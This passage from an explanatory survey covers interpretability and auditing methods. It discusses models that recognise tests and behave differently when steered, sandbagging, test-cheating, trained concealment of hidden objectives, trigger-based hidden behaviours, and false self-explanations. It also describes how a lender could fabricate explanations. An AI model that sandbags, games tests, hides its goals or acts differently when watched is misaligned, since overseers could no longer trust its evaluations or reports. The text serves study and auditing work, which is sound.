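The result shows where in the model the gap has its effect, but not what the activation represents. It might represent total experience or an impression of unreliability. To help decide between these, the company could patch in the same activation from an applicant with an equally long gap but many more years of work. If the activation represents total experience, this should make rejection less likely. Patching can also miss a cause when the model has two routes to the same answer, just as removing one problem had no effect on the "or" tool.

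Steering changes an activation without taking a replacement from another run. The researcher chooses a direction v, often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds a multiple of it:

new h = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α weakens it. Researchers can therefore test what the model does when it represents a concept more or less strongly. But a change large enough to alter the model's behaviour may take the activation outside its normal range. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms.

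Circuit tracing combines reading and changing activations to follow a computation over several steps. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model's layers, made up of 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.
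4. Remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
5. Strengthen or suppress the groups in the original model to test whether it responds as the resulting diagram predicts.

Researchers asked a model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", but the answer alone does not show whether the model identified Texas first or had memorised the association between Dallas and Austin. A diagram of the model's computation showed both a path through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

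Circuit tracing often fails to produce such a clear account. The researchers say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method takes the model's attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. In one example, a key step in finding an antonym involved a change in attention that the diagram could not show. Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well, as in the experiments on small XOR networks.

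### How Claude adds two numbers

Circuit tracing has shown that a model can give a false account of its own method even when its answer is right. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, they found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the result, activating a feature for sums near 92. The other added the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they produced the answer, 95.

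When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right result, so neither the answer nor the explanation would make a reader suspicious. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features as before.

The same features were also active when the prompt did not ask for a sum. One feature, which combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, was active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model appeared to be adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was adding. Black-box tests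 can show that a model often gets such years right, but they are unlikely to suggest that it uses the same components for citations and sums.

The finding covers only one model answering in one word. A model that writes out its working might well write down the carried 1 and use it. The researchers also studied a replacement model that imitates the original imperfectly, and they chose the labels themselves.

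Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account based on three mid-sized language models. They found that the models' activations represent numbers as a generalised helix, a spiral that advances as it turns. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the spirals that represent them, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. A spiral can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit, so this account may partly overlap with the one for Claude. But the two studies used different models and methods, so they do not show that all language models add in the same way.

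### Suppressing signs of test recognition

Activations can also help show whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being tested, both in scenarios designed to tempt it and in longer audits. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found directions in the activations using sparse-autoencoder features and pairs of contrasting prompts, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Steering against these directions made the model mention being tested less often, and sometimes made it misbehave more often. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a second-hand account, reports an increase in misbehaviour from 0% to 8%.

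The obvious interpretation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. If so, it could behave worse in real use than the ordinary results suggest. But steering with a direction built from statements about fiction and reality may also have weakened something else that prevents misbehaviour, such as the model's general caution. Repeating the experiment with unrelated directions of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the activations.

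In later experiments, the effect depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the same technique made that model modestly more willing to assist with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had limited effects on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

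Anthropic suggests another explanation for the results with Opus 4.6. The model may assess whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse. If so, it would also do this during genuine misuse attempts, and suppressing its suspicion of being tested would make it worse at spotting them. Zvi thinks this should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to check whether the same internal signs appear when real customers attempt misuse. If they do, the steered results are weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real.

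Anthropic reports that the activations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, seem to largely separate tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, so even a probe that separated tests from real conversations perfectly could not show a safety evaluator whether to discount the test results.

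The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model. They voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The system card also reports an internal measure of test recognition. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judging model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

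According to that post, the card gives little or no estimate of how much test recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the 43% depends on a judge's reading of the evidence. A high score indicates that the model recognised a test and that this seemed to matter to a choice. To show that it did matter, the researchers would have to suppress the recognition and see whether the choice changed. Even if the choice changed, the recognition could have made the model behave better or worse.

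### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for finding concepts that a model could put into words but has not. Their Jacobian lens corrects the main weakness of the logit lens, which treats an early activation as if it were a final one. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final activations, both at the same word and at later words. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

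J = average of ∂(final activations at this word or a later one) / ∂(activations at this word)

The lens reads a new activation h by multiplying it by J, rescaling the result and multiplying that by the model's final matrix W. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because an activation may lead to a particular word for reasons specific to one prompt. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged.

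In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with a "Rugby" component of the same size, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successive layers. The model wrote only the copied sentence, so a user could not have learned from the output whether it had done the calculation.

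The researchers also tested whether the part of an activation that the lens can read affects the model's answers more than the rest does. They took the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport or a country, and split it into the part that a combination of 16 lens words could express and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. They then repeated the swapping experiment with each part, scaled to the same strength. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the readable part and in 5% with the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they stopped it from influencing the readable part in later layers.

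This is strong evidence that only a small part of a representation determines what the model reports. A probe's success can therefore be misleading, because the probe might detect a concept in the remaining 93% or so, which had almost no influence on the answer.

In safety tests, the lens also sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model recognised an evaluation without saying so. Suppressing the corresponding representations could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This supports the system-card experiments with a different way of reading the activations, but it is again unclear what else the suppression affects.

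A model may be using a concept that does not appear in the lens. In one test, the model read a passage about past events and predicted the next word. It chose a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared as the model read the same passage. The model had used the tense both times, but the lens showed it only when the question required the model to name it. A company that looked for "woman" in the hiring tool's activations and found nothing could not rule out that the applicant's sex had played a part.

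The lens has other limits. It covers only concepts with a single-token name in the vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The researchers built the lens from the activations' effects on words, so its readings were bound to have some connection with what the model says. For that reason, the swapping experiments matter more than the word lists. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on a few related models. People outside Anthropic can try the method only on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does in reproducing a small example.

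The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their swapping results do not depend on the answer.

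## Experiments that compare methods with and without the weights

White-box methods give an investigator information that queries do not. To find out whether this information leads to better explanations, researchers need models whose behaviour they can already explain, and nobody has a complete explanation for an ordinary model. They therefore train test models with an implanted behaviour, which the literature calls "model organisms". A typical experiment has four steps:

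1. Researchers train a model to follow a hidden rule or habit. A hiring tool, for example, might learn to favour applicants who mention rowing.
2. They give the model to people or investigator agents who do not know what the habit is.
3. Some investigators can only chat with the model, while others also get a particular tool, such as a sparse autoencoder.
4. The researchers compare each investigator's guesses with the habit they implanted.

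Investigators must not be able to find the answer by accident. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws planted in medical prediction models. As a precaution, the researchers first checked all 32 models to make sure each flawed version answered in the same form as its clean counterpart.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams of people tried to find a model's hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective, which was to exploit the way the model's training rewarded it. Teams found suspicious features with sparse autoencoders, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that this was only one of several techniques in the experiment. The teams' success therefore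 does not show how much the activations contributed, since a team that notices a suspicious feature and then confirms it by questioning the model has used both kinds of access.

### The elicitation confounder

Suppose investigators with a white-box tool find the rowing habit in 60% of trials, and investigators who can only chat with the model find it in 40%. The tool may have revealed something that no question could, or the second group may have asked poor questions and might have found the habit with better ones. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. Experimenters can deal with it by giving the black-box group the best available ways to query the model, or by controlling what the model reveals about itself.

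One of the best ways to query a model is a prefill, which starts the model's reply for it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared prefills with white-box tools on three kinds of model:

- A model based on Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A model based on Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as an instruction to reply in Polish, but does not reveal what the instruction says.
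- Another model based on Gemma 2 9B gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what sort of secret to look for, and it guessed after reading one exchange and the output of one method. For the prefill, they asked the model being audited what its secret was and began its reply with "My secret is:". In a related method, they had that model write the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that training to keep a secret may affect only what the model writes as the assistant.

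With either method, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also did better than the exchange alone, but not as well as the prefills. Every method did badly with direct questions about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues say training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the prefills worked noticeably better when used to elicit the word in another language.

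The white-box tools may have done less well because of when the researchers used them. A model can refuse a direct question about its secret without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain it. The tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use what it knew. On those requests, the same tools barely helped when the researchers applied them to the original models, so the useful signal came from the training. Someone looking for bias in the hiring tool should therefore read its activations while it judges an application rather than while it answers questions about its own bias.

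This experiment gave the auditor only one exchange. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have revealed these secrets without any special method.

### What agents find with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it and with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, also in two ways, one of which worked better. An investigator agent questioned each model at length.

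The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

One tool used prefills, another had the model write the user's next message, and a third, text completion, had it continue plain text without the usual markers of a conversation. The agent used each of these either alone or with a helper, a second language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results.

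| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefill, user's message or text completion, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefill with a helper | 51.6% |
| User's message with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points by trying more inputs and more varied ones, without giving the agent any new access to the model. If the researchers had compared white-box tools only with unassisted prefills, they would have concluded that prefills were useless.

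White-box tools helped on only some models. For the models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the models trained on conversations with the same protection, they changed it by less than one point. With the stronger protection, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the models that combined demonstrations with the stronger protection, even the best tool scored only 2.1 points higher than ordinary chat.

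Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. On the easiest version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent started asking about policy. With an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent found the behaviour in 14 runs. But it found it in 15 using either prefills or text completion with a helper, so the weights were not needed. For the model that favours Anthropic's staff, none of the white-box tools helped, but having the model write the user's messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

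### Evidence that an agent fails to use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often leave tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's reply, it often used words the model would probably have written anyway.

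Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and missed some habits that ordinary chat usually reveals.

Finally, an agent may see relevant evidence but fail to interpret it correctly. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating. Agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went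 on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

The low scores for white-box tools therefore partly reflect Claude Haiku 4.5's ability as an investigator. A more capable investigator might do more with the same features, although it would probably ask better questions too. The researchers filtered out incoherent features and tuned the white-box tools on 12 of the models. But those tools read activations from 50 general prompts, while the helpers wrote new prompts for the agent and could take hints from it. This makes it hard to separate the value of white-box access from the effort that went into each tool.

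Many customers can't use some of the methods labelled "black-box" here. Prefills, having the model write the user's message, and text completion need only text, but the provider has to allow them, and ordinary chat interfaces don't. For a customer who can only set instructions and send messages, the relevant figure is 35.5% rather than 58.0%. Someone with the weights can use all of these methods without permission. In this experiment, unrestricted querying helped more than any tool for reading activations.

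### Predicting decisions from ten examples

Zhong and colleagues dealt with the elicitation confounder by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models, based on Gemma 2 2B, to answer "yes" or "no" to a decision in one of three scenarios, such as buying a car. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and each model followed a decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third learned to give false reasons based on other fields, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

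The investigator received a model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 used this information to propose a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's answers, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Information added to the ten examples | True reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
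|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason, from a prefill | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

For the prefill, the researchers wrote the model's answer followed by "because" and let the model continue. When the model's reasons were true, the prefill beat every white-box tool. When they were false, it did slightly worse than the examples alone, and the investigator's rules mentioned the misleading fields more often than chance. The prefill is therefore a good tool only if the model's reasons are true, and an investigator usually doesn't know whether they are.

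Relevance patching, a relative of the gradient methods, scored about 79% regardless of the model's statements about itself. Gradients scored slightly lower. The other white-box tools made no reliable difference.

To see why, the researchers looked at the importance scores each tool gave the fields. In the car scenario, whether a field was part of the model's rule explained 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching and 19% for gradients, after allowing for which field it was and its value. For the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders, it explained 2% or less. The logit lens scores depended mostly on the field itself, so a field like "colour" might get a high score whether or not the model used it. Unlike gradients, which showed what affected the model's answer, these two tools showed what the model represented.

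Accurate predictions required more than identifying the right fields. For models not trained to give reasons, relevance patching raised the investigator's score for naming the right fields from 62% to 78%, but raised its prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points. An investigator that knows horsepower matters still has to find the level at which the answer changes, and ten random examples may not include a car near that level. When the rules used four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

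The advantage of relevance patching shrank as the number of examples grew. With three examples instead of ten, it led by about ten points on the models that gave no useful reasons. This is consistent with the limit that Zhong and colleagues proved, since an internal signal can add less when more answers are available.

A simple program without any white-box information did almost as well as relevance patching. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% on the models not trained to give reasons, compared with 79.7% for relevance patching, and 78.5% on those that gave false reasons, compared with 78.7%. The program had an unfair advantage because it assumed that the rule was a decision tree. Even so, its results suggest that part of what relevance patching added was already in the answers and that the language model had failed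 to extract it.

The experiment also prevented the investigator from choosing its own inputs. Changing one field at a time would often have revealed which fields mattered and where the answer changed.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether they had used the white-box tools badly. They had Claude Code, an automated coding agent, spend about 25 hours and roughly $600 trying to improve the investigator. It tried 78 variants but gained only one or two points over relevance patching and found no useful new source of information inside the models.

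### Behaviour behind a trigger

In the experiments so far, an investigator could usually make the hidden behaviour appear by asking about the right subject. Querying is much less effective when a model behaves unusually only after a trigger that nobody would guess.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, studied models that refer to a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message begins with a code containing three secret digits. They compared ordinary questioning with a method that uses the weights:

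1. Take one original model and make thousands of altered versions, each with its own hidden topic and code.
2. Train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, so that any altered version with the adapter attached correctly answers the question "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Attach the adapter to an altered version that played no part in the training, and ask it the same question.

The adapter was trained on 4,660 altered models and tested on another 100. For comparison, another language model, o4-mini, guessed the topic of each of those 100 models from its replies to 20 ordinary questions. With Qwen3-4B as the original model, the adapter scored 4.76 and o4-mini scored 1.38 on a five-point scale of how closely the guess matched the true topic.

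This gap is much larger than in any of the experiments above because, without the code, the 20 questions almost never produced the hidden behaviour. When the researchers added the code to each question, the replies revealed the topic about as well as the adapter did. The weights helped because they contained a record of behaviour that the questions did not bring out.

Twenty ordinary questions are a weak test of black-box access, though. There are only 1,000 three-digit codes, so an outsider who knew the form of the trigger could try them all. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which an outsider would be much less likely to try.

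The adapter also had serious limits. When the researchers trained one to report the secret digits instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right. The topic adapter was almost useless on models that had learned a news story, scoring 1.25. It could find a hidden topic because the researchers had decided in advance to look for one. Training an adapter also requires access to the original model, which Marks and colleagues did not allow in their game.

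Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, likewise found that query-only audits missed a model's narrow hidden loyalty to a politician when the auditors didn't know which politician it favoured, and rarely detected it even when they did.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model can score low on a test because it lacks an ability or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could tell the two apart. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The second team could compare the five models with a weaker model that it knew to be harmless.

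In the first phase, the investigators spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that a sandbagging model named Cedar was the only one fit for use.

Most of the mistakes came from black-box evidence. The investigators expected a sandbagging model to improve suspiciously when they changed its prompt, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. They also took ordinary errors as evidence of sandbagging. They were 95% confident that one harmless model was sandbagging, when it was a copy of the weak comparison model, padded to look larger.

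The probes for signs of deception in the activations had flagged Cedar on many of the tests, but the investigators did not trust them enough to act on this. Odd habits of style in Oak, the other sandbagging model, and in one of the harmless models also set off the probes, and the investigators could not reliably tell these false alarms from signs of deception. One of Oak's probes also failed the investigators' own check, so they rightly ignored it. After the game, the researchers found that looking more closely at which words set off each probe would have increased confidence in some of them, but not produced conclusive evidence.

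In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. They took one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and the investigators' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train all of them on every test. When the researchers later tried the method on Oak, its score rose by about 35 points on the one test where it was sandbagging.

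Training on a single demonstration was enough to restore both models' full performance. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by ten points. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, since training removes the poor performance whatever caused it. But an evaluator who wants to explain the original score still has to distinguish a model that was holding back from one that learned from the example.

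The study covered ten models, five of them simpler ones from a practice round, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate how often any of these methods succeeds. The researchers warn that the sandbagging they trained into their models directly may be easier to remove than sandbagging that develops without anyone intending it.

### How the test model was made

The same worry applies to every experiment with an implanted behaviour. Brief training on one narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier draft of their study, where white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. The advantage disappeared when they mixed ordinary conversations into its training.

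Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have three harmless habits: making false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They taught each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the habits with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

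How easily the tools found a habit depended strongly on how the model had learned it. Six of the seven training methods added the habit after the model's normal training. The seventh, which is more realistic, built the habit into a stage of that training and often made it harder to find. Habits learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still to find. No other training method produced habits that were consistently easy or hard to find across habits, tools and types of model.

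How well a method works also depends on the habit it is used to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) implanted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an agent look for them. All three white-box tools helped the agent on the models with a racial bias, but steering lowered its score by 0.21 on those with an age bias. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the agent found it through queries alone (a correlation of 0.79).

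A ranking of tools from one set of test models may therefore not hold for another, which weakens the case both for and against white-box tools. Most of the models in these studies have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and nobody knows which way of implanting a behaviour is closest to how commercial models acquire theirs.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that occurred in ordinary models rather than implanted ones. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had another language model pick out surprising responses. An investigator agent then edited the prompt behind each surprising response in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

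In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of the model's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. The model had relied on the range suggested by the original names instead of following the arithmetic.

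The researchers used these results to test white-box tools. They showed a second agent the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents had only this text, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few sentences.

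None of the tools improved predictions about either model studied, even with predictors from three companies, including Claude Opus 4.8. The tools influenced the agents' answers, but misled the agents about as much as they helped. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the agents used each tool, without success, so the tools' failure is unlikely to be due to a lack of effort.

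The main difficulty resembles the one that Zhong and colleagues found. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An agent that learns that the model was representing "maximum" and "a range of numbers" still has to guess whether the name caused the mistake.

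The tools may also be extracting too little from the activations. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), by a different group, had an agent search a database for similar activations instead of using a tool that needs special training. It reports that this matched or beat sparse autoencoders and activation oracles on several tasks, including finding secrets. The agent still needed access to the activations, so the result is evidence against those two tools, not against looking inside models.

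Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, the only white-box information that consistently helped in the decision-tree experiment. They also excluded steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene in the model might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their negative finding therefore applies to tools that read activations, and to questions about how a particular edit would change a response. The researchers got the correct answers to those questions by editing prompts and counting responses, which takes only black-box access and cost them about one to two dollars per behaviour.

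## Whether a provider's own explanations can be checked from outside

A person affected by an automated decision usually can't run experiments on the model behind it and has to rely on an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. That organisation controls the model and may have reasons to hide how it works. For example, a lender that refuses older applicants because of their age would prefer to give another reason.

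### Why one explanation can always fit

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a lender to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour and tells them something else. Their argument assumes a strict kind of explanation, in which a reason works as a rule. If "income below £45,000" explains a refusal, the lender must refuse everybody with an income below £45,000. An applicant can check that the condition is true of her and that it fits her verdict. She can't check whether the lender applies the rule to anyone else, so a dishonest lender can do the following:

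1. Reach a verdict with the real model, which takes age into account.
2. Construct a second model that ignores age but gives this applicant the same verdict.
3. Explain the second model, and send that explanation with the real model's verdict.

Step 2 is always possible because the second model has to match only one verdict. Of all the possible yes-or-no rules that ignore age, exactly half give a particular applicant the verdict the lender needs. If the real model is a decision tree, the lender can remove each test of age and keep the branch that this applicant follows. An applicant with only her own explanation therefore cannot refute it.

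Several explanations can contradict one another, though. Suppose the lender secretly refuses everyone aged 60 or over and approves everyone else.

| Applicant | Age | Income | Debt | Verdict | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62 | £40,000 | £5,000 | Refuse | Income below £45,000 |
| Ben | 35 | £50,000 | £5,000 | Approve | Income of £45,000 or more |
| Carla | 35 | £40,000 | £5,000 | Approve | Debt below £10,000 |

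If Ana and Ben compare letters, they will find nothing wrong. But Carla's approval contradicts the reason the lender gave Ana, because the two have the same income and debt, and no rule based on those alone could approve Carla and reject Ana. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair, and prove that at least one such pair exists whenever a model's verdicts depend on a forbidden feature. However, only a search of every possible input is guaranteed to find one.

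To estimate how hard it would be to find a conflict, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status (a single feature). They then replaced one customer's values for these features with another's. Replacing all four changed the verdict 4.25% of the time, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs to have a 99% chance of finding a conflict when all four are replaced, and 2,555 when only sex and marital status is. If the pairs are independent, these rates imply only about 106 and 1,700.

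"Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem" concludes that the difficulty of detecting a false explanation from outside undermines the whole idea of explaining a remote model to its users. That is convincing for an applicant who receives one decision from a lender. A company with API access could cheaply submit a few thousand pairs of similar applications and compare the explanations, unless the provider limited its queries. The company would also have to know which features the model uses, since the lender could otherwise attribute different verdicts to some other difference between the two applicants.

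This search compares verdicts on matched applications, as the experiments with names and dialects did, and doesn't use the lender's explanations. The explanations are useful only because they contain claims that other people's verdicts might contradict, and the lender can make a contradiction less likely by giving narrower reasons. For example, many applicants have an income below £45,000, but very few have an income between £39,900 and £40,100 and a debt between £4,900 and £5,100.

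### Pooling decisions and explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data a group of users would need to check explanations like these. They treat each explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that supposedly predicts the model's verdicts inside it. An auditor collects the details, verdicts and explanations of randomly chosen applicants. For each explanation, the auditor can look for other applicants in the region and count how often the rule gets their verdicts wrong. The auditor then tries to estimate what share of the explanations have an error rate above some threshold.

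The answer depends on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality, the share of the population that falls inside an explanation's region. When regions differ in size, the smallest one counts. They prove that for any auditing method and almost any population, there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat the method at least a third of the time if the number of applicants is no more than

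n = c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

where λ is the locality, ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and c and k are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so halving the locality roughly doubles the data the auditor needs. They also describe an auditing method whose data requirement grows at about this rate, which confirms that locality is the main obstacle.

If a rule applies to 1% of all applicants, a pool of 3,000 should include about 30 people who can test it. If it applies to one in a million, the pool will probably include nobody except the person who received the explanation. The lender could then state any rule that fits that person's verdict.

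Regions tend to cover less of the population as the number of features grows. If a region includes half the population on each feature, and the features are independent, it contains about one person in a thousand with 10 features and about one in a billion with 30. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a similar result for an artificial population that lies on three nested spheres, where the model gives one verdict on the middle sphere and the opposite verdict on the other two. With d features, any explanation that uses a linear rule in a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. This limit is one person in nine with three features, about one in 20,000 with ten, and about one in 94 billion with 24, the number of features in the German bank data.

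They designed this example to be difficult, and they did not measure how local explanations are in actual use. Anchors is a method that gives ranges of features within which the verdict stays mostly the same. They accept that auditors may be able to check it on tables with few features. SHAP falls outside their framework because its scores don't define a region or a rule.

Their auditor also can't choose the inputs. A company with access to the hiring tool could write and submit a hundred applications that fall inside a stated region, but a group of rejected applicants has only the decisions its members received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an outside auditor checking explanations of complex models will need more access, which might require legal powers to inspect the model.

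### What honest explanations add

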